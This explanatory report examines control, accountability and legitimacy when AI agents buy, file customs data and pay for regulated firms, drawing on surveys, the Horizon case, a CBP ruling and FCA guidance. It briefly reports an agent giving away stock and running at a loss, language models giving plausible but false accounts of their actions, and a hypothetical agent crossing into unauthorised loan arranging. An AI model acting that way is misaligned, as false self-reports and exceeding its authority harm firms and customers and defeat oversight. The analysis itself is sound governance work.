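# Organisational legitimacy and control when AI agents handle regulated goods and money

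## What it means for an AI agent to act for a regulated firm

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person, works out the steps itself and acts on outside systems, for example by placing an order or making a payment. Firms now use agents to buy stock, prepare customs data, write manufacturing procedures, pay suppliers and place trades. Much of this work is regulated, meaning that the law allows it only under a licence or if it meets set standards. In the United Kingdom, for instance, a firm needs authorisation or an exemption to offer specified financial services.

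A firm that hands regulated work to an AI agent keeps its legal duties. It therefore needs institutional control, which is the practical ability to set, limit, check, stop and correct what people and machines do in its name. It also needs legitimacy, which is the general belief that its conduct is proper and that it has the right to act as it does.

### Advice and action

Until recently, most business AI gave advice. A credit-scoring program produced a score, and an employee decided on the loan. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a shift from AI as a tool of production to systems that take general instructions, form plans and enter into transactions. OpenAI released an early example, Operator, in January 2025. It used a web browser by typing, clicking and scrolling.

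The important change for a regulated firm comes when an AI can act without anyone's approval. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that regulatory responsibility stays the same while the AI only analyses and presents information, because a person still makes the final decision. Staff may start to approve whatever the system suggests, but the firm is responsible for preventing that through training and procedures. An agent, by contrast, can carry out its own decisions. It can also use software tools, recruit other AI systems and change its plan as new information comes in.

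Reed and colleagues distinguish goal autonomy, the power to decide what to achieve, from solution autonomy, the power to decide how to achieve it. The human user keeps goal autonomy, while the agent receives solution autonomy, which is the source of the unexpected actions. For example, a purchasing manager who tells an agent to keep a product in stock at the lowest cost has set the goal, and the agent then chooses the supplier, quantity, date and route.

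The manager can write fuller instructions, but they help only up to a point. Hadfield and Koh argue that a statement of what an AI system should pursue is incomplete in the same way as a contract, which cannot provide for every contingency. For example, an instruction to keep costs down leaves open what to do about a cheap supplier with doubtful paperwork, so the agent will have to decide.

An AI agent given a sensible goal can still lose money through the way it pursues that goal. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a small experiment in 2025 in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees wanted, set prices and make a profit. Claude found suppliers for specialty drinks and adjusted its stock to demand. It also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees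 who asked for them, and ended the month at a loss. Months later, a version with newer models and a second agent as "CEO" did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a games console.

Firms have always answered for employees who use their discretion badly, but Reed and colleagues find it too generous to compare an AI agent to such an employee. An agent may mistake correlation for cause, and one built by an outside company may have a very different tolerance for risk from the firm's. The firm also cannot rely on the agent's account of why it acted, since a language model will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. This is probably the most serious difficulty for a regulated firm, which has to give reasons to its regulator.

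Definitions of an agent differ on borderline cases. The definition in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) covers any system that selects and takes actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. This includes the common arrangement in which an agent does most of a job alone and waits for a person's approval at one or two steps.

### A medicines importer

Suppose a wholesaler imports medicines under licence and buys an antibiotic from a manufacturer abroad. Its purchasing manager tells an AI agent to keep six weeks' supply in stock within a quarterly budget, and gives it logins for the supplier's ordering site, the customs software, the company's bank account and the carrier's booking system. When stock runs low, the agent orders a consignment, prepares the customs data, pays the supplier and instructs the carrier to take the goods to the warehouse.

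| Step | What it touches | Whether the firm can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Order the consignment | Money, because the order commits the firm to pay; goods, once the supplier ships | Usually, until the supplier accepts; after that, on the supplier's terms |
| Prepare the customs data | A regulator, the customs authority; money, through the duty owed | Freely before filing; afterwards by a correction, with the first version still on file |
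| Pay the supplier | Money | Rarely; once the money has arrived, the firm depends on the supplier to return it |
| Send the goods to the warehouse | Goods; a regulator, because rules on medicines cover transport and storage | In part; the firm can redirect or hold the boxes, but it cannot restore medicine that heat has spoiled |

The last column assumes an ordinary bank transfer, and the details vary with the contract and the country. Only some of these steps are regulated activities for the importer. It needs a licence to deal in medicines, and its customs data must meet legal standards, but it needs no licence to pay its own bills. But payment is the hardest step to reverse, so a firm that checked only the regulated steps would leave its money at risk.

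An error in one step can also carry into later ones. If the agent orders the wrong strength of the antibiotic, it may repeat the mistake in the customs data, pay for the wrong goods and fill the warehouse with them, while all the documents match. Someone who notices before the payment can probably cancel the order at little cost. A day later, the firm would have to correct the customs entry, request a refund and deal with a pallet of medicine it did not want.

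Blycha and colleagues separate technical access from legal authority. Current protocols can establish that an agent exists and that a system admitted it, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly authorised it to act. The importer's bank, for example, may see only that the agent entered the correct password.

### Control, accountability and liability

Regulation has generally rested on the idea, stated by Reed and colleagues, that those who control a process can be responsible for it. With an AI agent, control and responsibility can separate, so this section distinguishes between control, accountability and liability. Control is the practical ability already described. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Liability is the legal duty to compensate, or to suffer a penalty, for a loss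 or a breach.

Suppose the importer's agent enters the wrong number of packs in the customs data. The agent runs on a software company's servers, and only that company can change or stop it. The customs authority demands an explanation from the importer and could order closer inspection of future consignments. If the error did not change the duty and carries no penalty, the importer is accountable to the authority for an agent it did not control, but it is not liable for the error.

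The same error delays a lorry, and the haulage contract sets a fixed charge for each day of delay, whatever the cause. The importer must pay the haulier but does not have to give it reasons, so it is liable to the haulier without being accountable to it, and again has no control. The software company has control because it could have stopped the agent at any moment. If its contract excludes compensation and no authority supervises it, it has neither liability nor accountability.

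The software itself is a poor candidate for legal responsibility. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision that Blycha and colleagues cite, the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

### The chain behind an agent

The software company in that example is one link in a longer chain. A developer trains the underlying model. An integrator adapts the model into a product for a particular trade or use, and several integrators may work on one product in turn. The deploying firm uses the product in its own business. The last link is the affected person, who experiences the result but had no part in producing it. In the importer's case, this could be a pharmacist whose delivery fails to arrive, or the patient waiting for it.

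Reed and colleagues point out that no one in this chain sees all of it. The developer may know that its model misreads scanned invoices, while the importer knows that its supplier sends only scans, and neither fact reaches the person who needs it. Some risks appear only when the parts are used together. Lawyers disagree about who should be held responsible for such failures.

They also disagree about names, which can seriously mislead a reader. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the company that adapts the model. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies the same word to the organisation that uses the finished system under its own authority.

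| Role | Name in Reed and colleagues | Name in the EU AI Act | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Provider of a general-purpose AI model | The company that trained the model |
| Integrator | Deployer | Provider of an AI system | The company that sells the import software |
| Deploying firm | User | Deployer | The medicines importer |
| Affected person | Recipient | Affected person | The pharmacist or patient |

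A contract that requires "the deployer" to keep logs could therefore bind either the software company or the importer, depending on whose definition the drafter had in mind.

A firm can also become a provider under the Act without meaning to. Gardhouse and colleagues explain the rule in Article 25(2), which EU lawmakers amended in June 2026. A firm that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that the system becomes "high-risk" counts as its provider from then on and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider must then give the firm technical documentation, an account of known limitations and failures, and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt the system in that way.

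Under the EU AI Act, high-risk systems are, broadly, products or safety components covered by listed EU product laws, and systems for use in eight listed areas. Ordering and paying for medicines does not obviously fit either category, so an agent may handle tightly regulated goods without falling under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. If the importer used the same general-purpose assistant to sort job applicants, the importer could well become the provider of a high-risk system.

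### How far firms had gone by late 2026

The closest measure of agents like the importer's is a survey that the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) released on 3 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026), EY and the research firm Oxford Economics questioned 1,754 senior business and government leaders. Agents could make or approve material business decisions at 41% of their organisations, initiate financial transactions at 21%, and sign and execute contracts at 19%. Lower-risk internal work was more common, at 83%.

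These figures cover what agents are permitted to do and give little indication of how much they do. An organisation whose agent may pay one small bill counts the same as one whose agent runs all its purchasing, and the sample was not confined to regulated firms. The answers about control are more troubling. Only 65% of respondents said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately, and only 6% reported monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents. On these figures, at least 35% of the organisations had let agents make or approve material decisions without that coverage.

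Fewer firms had made agents routine in the departments an importer would need. In McKinsey's annual survey, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling agents somewhere in the business, compared with 22% from smaller ones (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks down by department the 1,719 responses, which McKinsey gathered in May and June 2026. Five per cent reported scaling agents in supply chain or inventory management, 5% in strategy and corporate finance, and 5% in risk, legal and compliance. Manufacturing was lowest, at 3%. Much of the gap between EY's 21% and McKinsey's 5% probably comes from differences in the questions, since a firm can let an agent pay a bill long before it builds a department around agents.

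Financial firms seem to be further along. *An eye on AI in financial services*, the law firm Burges Salmon's commentary on a global survey of the sector, reports that around 21% of firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage. It suggests that these were mostly young technology companies with products for narrow, repeatable tasks.

Official statistics cover AI of every kind and suggest a slower start. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses a US Census Bureau survey to which about 117,000 businesses responded, roughly one in ten of those approached. About 18% used AI at all, and those that did were least likely to use it in distribution, production and sourcing. The share rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census figure of 18% with an employment-weighted estimate of 78% from another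 survey of American firms, taken only a month earlier. With estimates this far apart, no single percentage is very reliable, but an importer that let an agent run all four steps would still have been an early case in late 2026.

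## Why a firm needs its automated decisions to be accepted as legitimate

A firm that is among the first to hand regulated work to AI agents cannot defend itself by pointing to common practice. Customers, suppliers and regulators have to judge for themselves what it is doing, and their judgement affects what they will let it do. Because legitimacy depends on their perception, they can wrongly grant or deny it.

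Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues (2016), in *Organizational Legitimacy*, distinguish four states of legitimacy. People accept an organisation when they take it for granted, and judge it proper when they have examined it and approved. They may also debate it, or reject it as illegitimate. For example, shoppers accept an old food company without thinking about it, while inspectors check it regularly and find it proper. Unthinking acceptance is more secure than approval after examination. A medicines importer that replaces its buyers with an AI agent may well move from accepted to debated before any delivery has gone wrong.

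### Three grounds for accepting a decision

Most later research follows the sociologist Mark Suchman's account of three kinds of legitimacy in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995). Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the self-interest of the people judging the organisation, moral legitimacy on their approval of what it does, and cognitive legitimacy on whether they can make sense of it or take it for granted.

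Suppose the importer runs short of its antibiotic and its agent has to divide 400 packs among the pharmacies that ordered them. A pharmacist who receives her usual quantity has a pragmatic reason to accept the agent, whatever she thinks of automation, but she will probably stop supporting it if her deliveries are cut. The moral question is whether the agent divided the packs properly. If it favoured the pharmacies that pay fastest, patients' groups and even a pharmacist who gained could object, although every contract allowed it.

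Cognitive legitimacy depends on whether the decision makes sense to the people it affects. A rule such as "oldest orders first" needs little explanation. An agent that weighed hundreds of details about each pharmacy may have divided the packs better, but the importer will struggle to tell a pharmacist why she received twelve packs, and the agent's own explanation is too unreliable to help much.

This third kind is probably the hardest for a new technology to earn. Deephouse and colleagues recall a saying from the 1960s that nobody ever lost their job by buying IBM. IBM was the accepted choice, so managers had to justify only the alternatives. Today, a manager who gives purchasing to an AI agent has to justify that choice in a way that one who gives it to a clerk does not. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (2026) proposes and tests the related idea that individuals judge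 an organisation partly by whether it fits the category they expected. That research did not concern algorithms, but it suggests that a pharmacist might no longer see a wholesaler as quite a wholesaler if its software decides who gets medicine.

### When no office-holder decided

Most of this thinking goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber, who asked why people obey. He argued that authority in modern organisations rests largely on rules and offices. A customs officer can hold a consignment because the rules give that power to the post. The officer's personal qualities hardly matter, and a successor has the same power and the same limits.

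People can accept such authority while disliking its results. *Legitimacy as a social process* describes two ideas that the sociologists Dornbusch and Scott drew from Weber in 1975. Validity is a person's belief that they are obliged to obey, and propriety is their belief that the rules and procedures are good. An importer may think a customs rule is foolish and still comply because the officer was entitled to apply it.

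An AI agent fits part of Weber's account well, since it has no relatives to favour and can record everything it does. But it holds no office, because the rules of a regulated trade give powers and duties to the firm and certain people within it, not to software. The agent also chooses its own steps, so its decision may not follow from any rule that a person wrote. A pharmacist who is told that "the system" allotted her twelve packs may have to accept it under her contract, but she has little reason to think that anyone entitled to make the decision made it.

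The importer could respond with an allocation rule so strict that the agent only applies it. The authority would then come from the manager who adopted the rule, but the firm would lose much of the flexibility it bought the agent for. Alternatively, the importer could assign each class of the agent's decisions to a named manager who can explain and reverse them. This keeps the flexibility and is probably better for a firm that wants agents to do more than apply fixed rules. However, it works only if the manager has the time, information and power to do the job, which outsiders can seldom tell.

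### Oversight that exists on paper

Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), a classic article in sociology, examines the gap between an organisation's official arrangements and its daily work. Meyer and Rowan argue that many organisations adopt formal structures, such as offices, departments, programmes and policies, because society expects them to. The usual explanation had been that these structures served to coordinate work. A firm has a safety department partly because respectable firms have one. The department brings legitimacy, easier credit and some protection against negligence claims, whether or not it prevents accidents.

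Expected structures often get in the way of the work. A general rule suits some cases badly, and following it costs money. An organisation that enforced all its rules strictly would also produce a public record of its own failures. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations handle this by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structure for outsiders to see while letting actual practice differ from it. Managers leave the work to professionals, set vague goals and make inspection ceremonial. In one of their examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates. This works because people inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is doing their job, and tactfully overlook signs to the contrary.

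An oversight policy for AI agents can easily become decoupled from practice. Suppose the importer's policy, which its bank and customers can read, requires a manager to review every payment above £10,000. Late one afternoon, the agent puts forward ninety payments while a carrier waits, and the manager approves them all at once. The firm has followed its procedure, but nobody has reviewed the payments. Outsiders are then relying on a review that may not be happening, even if everyone acted in good faith. Whether reviewers catch errors when they do look is a separate problem, which a later section examines.

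Software widens the gap between a firm's policy and its practice. A clerk who has read a policy applies at least some of it at work, whereas an agent's instructions and the firm's policy are separate documents. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, call this the "compliance-as-PDF" problem because nothing in the agent's operation enforces the policy document, so the agent's behaviour can change while the document stays the same. They also examined the regulatory filings of 100 of the largest money managers in the United States. Seventy-five disclosed some use of AI, and only 24 of those disclosed a formal policy for governing it. Some of the other 51 may have had a policy that they did not mention, and the filings cannot show whether the 24 followed theirs.

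Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be most common where outsiders find the product hard to judge, as with schooling, and less common where customers can inspect what they buy. A pharmacist supplied by the importer can count the packs, so wrong deliveries will come to light, but she cannot see whether a manager read the payment list. Decoupling is therefore more likely in the oversight of agents than in the goods they deliver.

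Meyer and Rowan argued that decoupling often helped an organisation survive, but later researchers were more wary of it. Deephouse and colleagues cite a 2010 study by MacLean and Behnam, who suggested that decoupled compliance programmes can lead to misconduct and then to outside challenges.

### What a firm loses with its legitimacy

A firm that loses legitimacy usually loses customers and partners first. Deephouse and colleagues argue that most of them will do business only with organisations they regard as legitimate, and that many avoid organisations whose legitimacy is under debate. They cite British Columbia, which decided to offer timber only to contractors that could show that they and their subcontractors worked to acceptable safety standards. A hospital could make a similar demand of the importer and of the company that supplies its agent.

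Some evidence links legitimacy to survival. In studies that Deephouse and colleagues review, Toronto non-profit organisations with more endorsements and outside ties survived at higher rates, and American hospitals with greater managerial and technical legitimacy were less likely to close. These are correlations, and well-run organisations probably both attract endorsements and survive longer.

A firm whose legitimacy is debated also loses freedom to act. Regulators and the public watch it more closely, and in one study that Deephouse and colleagues cite, regulators' sanctions restricted the kinds of loans that banks could make. In the extreme case, the firm loses its licence, which the next section covers.

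For auditors and insurers, the argument is an inference. An auditor saves work by relying on a client's controls. If she finds that managers approve the agent's payments without reading them, she has to test many more payments herself, and the client will pay for the extra hours. An insurer that cannot estimate how much an agent could lose in a night may raise the premium, exclude the agent's acts from cover or refuse to insure the firm.

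The evidence that legitimacy affects staff cooperation is a little stronger. Newman and colleagues found in 2020 that people regarded algorithmic decisions by personnel departments as reductive and unfair, and that these perceptions affected their commitment to the employer (reported in Martin and Waldman, 2022, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?*). If warehouse workers come to see the importer's agent the same way, they may stop reporting its mistakes, and the firm would lose one of its cheapest checks on the agent.

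### How people judge automated decisions

Martin and Waldman also ran the most direct experiment on what makes an automated decision acceptable. They wrote short descriptions of a company's computer program making a decision and varied the details at random. The program chose advertisements, suggested songs, took down videos, selected job applicants or decided which insurance claims to pay. Some descriptions added a good or bad outcome for the person concerned, an odd or objectionable factor behind the decision, or a safeguard. Respondents used a slider to show how far they agreed that the decision was legitimate, on a scale from −100 to +100 that they could not see.

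They did this in nine surveys, each with 384 to 538 respondents, to add one kind of detail at a time. About 4,200 completed surveys produced some 113,000 ratings. The respondents were Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

Ratings were much lower for important decisions. In the survey that described only the type of decision, ratings for hiring and insurance were 47 points lower than for advertisements and songs. Outcomes mattered about as much. A bad outcome lowered ratings by 37 points on simple averages, and by 44 once the analysis allowed for the type of decision. The drop was larger for trivial decisions than for important ones, perhaps because people expect a computer to get the easy ones right.

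The effect of a fair process was smaller and depended on the outcome. A right to appeal to a review board helped more than any other safeguard.

| What respondents read about the decision | Average rating without an appeal | Average rating with an appeal |
|---|---|---|
| It turned out well for the person | 33 | 36 |
| It turned out badly for the person | −4 | 18 |
| It rested partly on the day of the week | −22 | −13 |
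| It rested partly on the person's race | −34 | −32 |

An appeal barely changed how people rated a good outcome, but it raised the rating of a bad one by 22 points, closing about half the gap between the two. This evidence suggests that fair process helps a firm most when its agent has disappointed someone. Neither fair process nor a good outcome could make up for an unacceptable basis for the decision. When the program had used race, the average rating for a good outcome fell from 33 to −34.

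Other safeguards did worse than Martin and Waldman had predicted. In the survey that tested safeguards without mentioning outcomes, respondents rated decisions with an outside audit, an impact assessment or a professional overseer lower than decisions where the company only told people that a computer had decided. The overseer lowered the rating by about six points. Martin and Waldman suggest that people may not associate these measures with a guarantee of fairness, as they do an appeal. The affected person can also use an appeal themselves, whereas the other safeguards are the company's assurances about itself, which Meyer and Rowan's work gives people some reason to discount.

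Human involvement may still contribute to legitimacy. *Fair governance with humans and machines* reports an experiment with four arrangements, ranging from full human discretion to fully automated decisions. Participants rated machine predictions with a high degree of human involvement as the fairest and fully automated decisions as the least fair. This is compatible with Martin and Waldman's result, because the humans in these arrangements took part in the decision, while Martin and Waldman's overseer only supervised it. The experiment also asked about fairness, which is a different question from legitimacy.

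In the same experiment, participants' beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference in perceived fairness. An apparent preference for fair procedure may therefore partly be an expectation that the procedure will produce better decisions.

It is uncertain how far any of this applies to AI agents. Martin and Waldman's respondents judged "a computer program" in or before 2021, and views may have changed as agents became familiar. The scenario closest to the importer's business was an insurance claim, and a purchasing department may be less bothered than a member of the public. Respondents gave their ratings by moving a slider, which is easier than changing supplier, so the ratings may not predict what customers would do. Martin and Waldman claim only to have measured the relative weight of different factors, so the ranking deserves more trust than the exact numbers.

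### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office acted on the output of its software on a scale far larger than any experiment could. Self-employed sub-postmasters run many of its branches under contract. From 1999 the Post Office gave them Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. When a sub-postmaster counted less than that, the system showed a shortfall.

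Software faults made accounts show shortfalls when no money was missing, but the Post Office treated the figures as reliable and required sub-postmasters to make up the difference. Many did so from their own savings. The Post Office also investigated suspected offences itself and, in England and Wales, prosecuted sub-postmasters for theft, fraud and false accounting. A sub-postmaster who disputed the figures was arguing with the organisation that owned the records, demanded the money and decided whether to prosecute.

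Dillon, in *Government considers ending 'computer is right' rule following Horizon scandal*, puts the number of wrongful convictions at over 900. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained faults that could cause false shortfalls, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in a single judgment. Parliament then took the very unusual step of quashing convictions by statute, in the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024. Davies-Jones (2026), in *Letter from the Minister for Victims and Tackling Violence Against Women*, reports that by 23 October 2025 the Ministry of Justice had assessed 1,002 cases and identified 611 people whose convictions the Act had quashed. The figure of 611 is lower than 900 partly because the courts had already dealt with some cases and Scotland passed its own law.

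The cost of redress was still rising in 2026. The UK government's *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026) records payments of about £1,666 million to more than 13,300 claimants, an average of roughly £125,000 each. Less than a quarter of the money went through the two schemes for people with overturned convictions. Most went to sub-postmasters with other losses, such as money they had paid to cover shortfalls that never existed. Running the schemes had cost another £126.1 million in legal fees by the end of June, according to the UK government's *Post Office Horizon redress legal costs data as of 30 June 2026* (2026). The Post Office belongs to the state, and public money has paid for the redress, but a private importer could not count on public funding.

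The law of evidence made the prosecutions easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to prove that the computer was working properly. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 after a recommendation from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, according to Computer Weekly. Courts in England and Wales have since presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defendant can in principle challenge the presumption, but Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the necessary evidence is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system.

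Reform has been slow. In January 2025 the UK government published *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) to gather views on the presumption. Its press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, said the Horizon scandal had proved the presumption flawed. A year later Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69 and made prosecutors offer a reasonable demonstration that their hardware and software were reliable (UK Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill*). The law reform charity JUSTICE also pressed for a test of admissibility in its *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026), citing the spread of AI as a further reason.

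The House of Lords debated the legal presumption on computer evidence again on 10 March 2026 and left it in place. One peer called the presumption an "absurdity" (Hansard, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Global Relay's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, has spoken of work to bring the issue to its "logical conclusion". The presumption still appears to apply in late 2026.

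The Horizon case is useful evidence about misplaced acceptance. It doesn't show what happens when an AI agent acts alone, because Horizon only kept accounts and people decided what to do about them. The Post Office and the courts took the computer's accuracy for granted, which Suchman would call cognitive legitimacy, and their confidence kept the faults from being properly examined for years. A firm that deploys an AI agent could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. If the importer's agent records a delivery of 400 packs and the pharmacist insists that she received 40, a firm that bills her for 400 without investigating is treating her as the Post Office treated its sub-postmasters. She needs to be able to appeal to someone who can check the records and has no stake in their being right.

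### Whether compliance and good results would be enough

A sceptical manager might answer that a firm should obey the law and make sure that its agents decide well, without working on legitimacy separately. Much of the evidence fits this view. In Martin and Waldman's surveys, an appeal restored only part of the legitimacy lost through a bad outcome. In the Horizon case, the software's figures were wrong, and the Court of Appeal found serious failures in how the Post Office had investigated cases and disclosed evidence. Accurate software and lawful prosecutions would have prevented most of the harm.

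Yet people do reject decisions on other grounds. Decisions that rested partly on the day of the week averaged −22, though no discrimination law protects people from that. This is stronger evidence against the sceptic's case than the ratings for race, because using race to choose employees is generally illegal. The day-of-the-week survey did not mention outcomes, so no single result covers a decision that was lawful, successful and arbitrary. But respondents condemned the use of race even when the outcome was good, so success is unlikely to fully excuse an arbitrary reason.

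A firm also cannot rely on results alone to gain acceptance, because a bank or hospital has to decide whether to deal with the importer's agent before the agent has much of a record. Larsen (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding AI-Induced Field Change*, argues that high accuracy may not be enough where the stakes are high, and that such uses also need certification, testing and audit. People may accept that a component is accurate and still object to the larger arrangement in which a firm uses it.

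Larsen expects a field with few settled rules to change quickly and be more open to challenge, so complying with today's requirements also gives a firm limited protection against tomorrow's. The English presumption that computers work correctly supported the Post Office's reliance on Horizon in court for years, but it did nothing to preserve public confidence once the system's faults were known.

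The sceptic is probably right about much ordinary business. When an agent reorders packing tape, the supplier wants prompt payment and cares little how the agent chose. Legitimacy matters more when a decision affects people who cannot check it themselves or buy elsewhere, such as a pharmacist with twelve packs of an antibiotic and thirty patients waiting for it.

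## What regulators permit and what they can check

A pharmacist who cannot check an AI agent's decision has to hope that a regulator has checked the firm behind it. Regulators decide in advance who may carry out an activity, then monitor how those people and firms do it. AI agents have made monitoring much harder but have changed licensing little, because a licence can still reserve an act for approved people, whatever tools others might use.

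### Acts that need a licence

Customs brokers, who handle import paperwork for other companies, need a licence in the United States. eCFR's *Customs Brokers*, part of the US government's online edition of its regulations, requires an individual broker to be an American citizen aged at least 21, have a good moral character and score at least 75% in an examination. A company needs at least one officer who is a licensed broker. Anyone who intentionally does customs business for others without a licence faces a penalty for each transaction.

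No AI agent could meet these conditions. The rules don't mention AI, but they exclude it by defining the work reserved for those who meet them. This work, "customs business", covers dealings with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) about the entry of goods, their classification and value, and the duty owed. It also covers preparing any part of a document intended for filing with CBP, even if the preparer never signs or files it. Merely passing on finished data is exempt.

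An importer that acts solely on its own account is exempt too, as are regular employees who act only for it. If the medicines importer had an American branch, the branch could prepare its own customs entries without a licence, and giving the work to an AI agent would probably not change that. The company that supplies the agent is in a weaker position because it serves many importers, and it needs to know when selling them software becomes doing their customs business.

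### The customs platform ruling

CBP dealt with that question in ruling HQ H350722, dated 16 January 2026. The ruling concerned an unnamed foreign company that had no broker's licence, ran an online platform for importers and charged them for several services. CBP considered each service separately.

The platform introduced importers to licensed brokers, who then made the customs entries. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, reports that CBP allowed this because the company neither helped decide what information a broker needed nor sent that information to CBP. But the importer and broker had to arrange the broker's power of attorney directly with each other. CBP also worried about the chat function, since brokers using it could expose their clients' confidential information to the company.

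CBP objected to the platform's optical character recognition tool, which scanned shipping documents, extracted the details needed for an entry and could fill them in. Diaz and Pirson (2026) quote CBP's view that an unlicensed entity "cannot decide what data should appear on an entry", whether it extracts the data by hand or automatically. The objection would also have applied if the platform had used a tool built by another unlicensed company.

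The decision on the platform's AI classification tool was closer. Every imported product needs a tariff code. The first six digits come from an international system that most trading countries use, and the United States adds more digits for its own duty rates and statistics. An importer could enter a product's name, material and use, and the tool would suggest codes.

US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) held that suggesting a six-digit tariff code was not customs business. Six digits are too few for an American customs entry, so the suggestion is only general information about a product. An eight- or ten-digit code can be used in the entry. If the customer had also engaged a broker through the platform, a tool suggesting the longer code was in effect directing both of them on how to prepare the documents for a real shipment, and giving that direction requires a licence.

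Lawyers give slightly different accounts of what such tools may still do. Finn (2026) writes in *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI* that a tool may be permissible if it gives only general guidance, operates separately from brokers' services and carries a meaningful disclaimer. Diaz and Pirson report that providing more than six digits of a tariff code generally requires a licence if the code may eventually be used for an entry, so a cautious developer would limit the tool to six.

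Finally, the company had completed and submitted CBP Form 5106, which registers a new importer, for several customers. CBP held that only a licensed broker may do this for someone else. Finn notes that CBP had never said so explicitly before.

As the law firms report it, none of this reasoning depended on how accurate the tools were. A perfect ten-digit classifier would still have needed a licensed broker. CBP had earlier applied the same rule to human workers, when a licensed broker wanted to pay an unlicensed foreign company to read shipping documents, pick out the data and type it into the broker's software. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CBP reiterates limitation on entry preparation work by non brokers* reports that CBP considered this impermissible, even though the foreign company would not itself have sent anything to CBP.

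Diaz and Pirson conclude that AI can connect people but cannot replace American brokers, even in their analytical work. Their conclusion goes further than the ruling, which restricts unlicensed companies and does not stop a licensed broker from using AI in its own office. The case is harder when a broker rents an agent from an unlicensed software company. The arrangement looks much like the foreign typing service if the agent runs on that company's servers and chooses the data for each entry, but more like ordinary office software if the broker runs the agent and checks its work.

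### A broker's duty to supervise

A licensed customs broker must exercise "responsible supervision and control". Federal regulations define this as the degree of supervision and control needed to handle the broker's customs business properly, including making sure that employees give substantially the same quality of service that the broker itself owes. The definition sets no fixed number of checks, but US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) lists factors it may consider when judging whether a broker has done enough.

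The broker is also strictly responsible for what an authorised employee does within the scope of the job. It is responsible for the employee's other acts if it would have foreseen them with reasonable care. These provisions concern human employees, not AI agents. But the general duty covers all of a broker's customs business, so a broker whose AI agent drafts 500 entries a day probably has to supervise that work to the same standard.

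The standard may be difficult to meet. A supervisor who knows that a clerk is careless with valuations can check those valuations. But an agent may handle a hundred valuations well and then make an error no clerk would make, or behave differently after the developer updates the model. The broker therefore needs to keep testing the agent's work even after a long run of good entries.

### Financial agents in the United Kingdom

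In November 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, set out its expectations in *Our approach to Agentic AI*. Its main concern is agents that go beyond giving information and start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists the activities that may need authorisation, including payment services, financial promotions, some information services, credit broking and financial advice.

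Companies, including social media platforms, cannot avoid authorisation by calling themselves technology providers. Parliament sets the boundary of regulation, and whether a company falls within it depends on what its agent does for users. The medicines importer needs no authorisation to pay its own suppliers, but a software company whose agent moves money for hundreds of importers should check whether it is providing a payment service.

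The boundary is harder to watch with agents than with ordinary software. The FCA warns that some products may need authorisation at launch, while others may come within regulation as they develop. An agent that chooses its own steps might even cross the boundary during a task. If asked to cut household bills, it could go from explaining credit cards to arranging a loan. A company that wants to stay outside regulation therefore needs software that blocks such acts. Reed and colleagues similarly think regulated firms need technical limits on what an agent can do, as well as policies for reviewing its decisions.

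Authorised firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance, whether they built the AI system or bought it. The FCA expects them to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates and what controls it needs, both in real time and under stress. They must also prepare for customers who use their own agents. A bank, for instance, has to work out whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and whether to accept the agent's payment instructions.

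The FCA does not plan extra regulations for AI and will rely on its existing principles, which it thinks cope better with fast-moving technology. This spares firms a rulebook that could soon be out of date but leaves them unsure what will satisfy the regulator. In July 2026, Reed and colleagues found that firms were reluctant to build safeguards that might not meet expectations they did not yet know. The November publication sets out what firms must understand about their agents, but it is less clear how much understanding will be enough when an agent's behaviour is partly unpredictable.

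### Permission in stages

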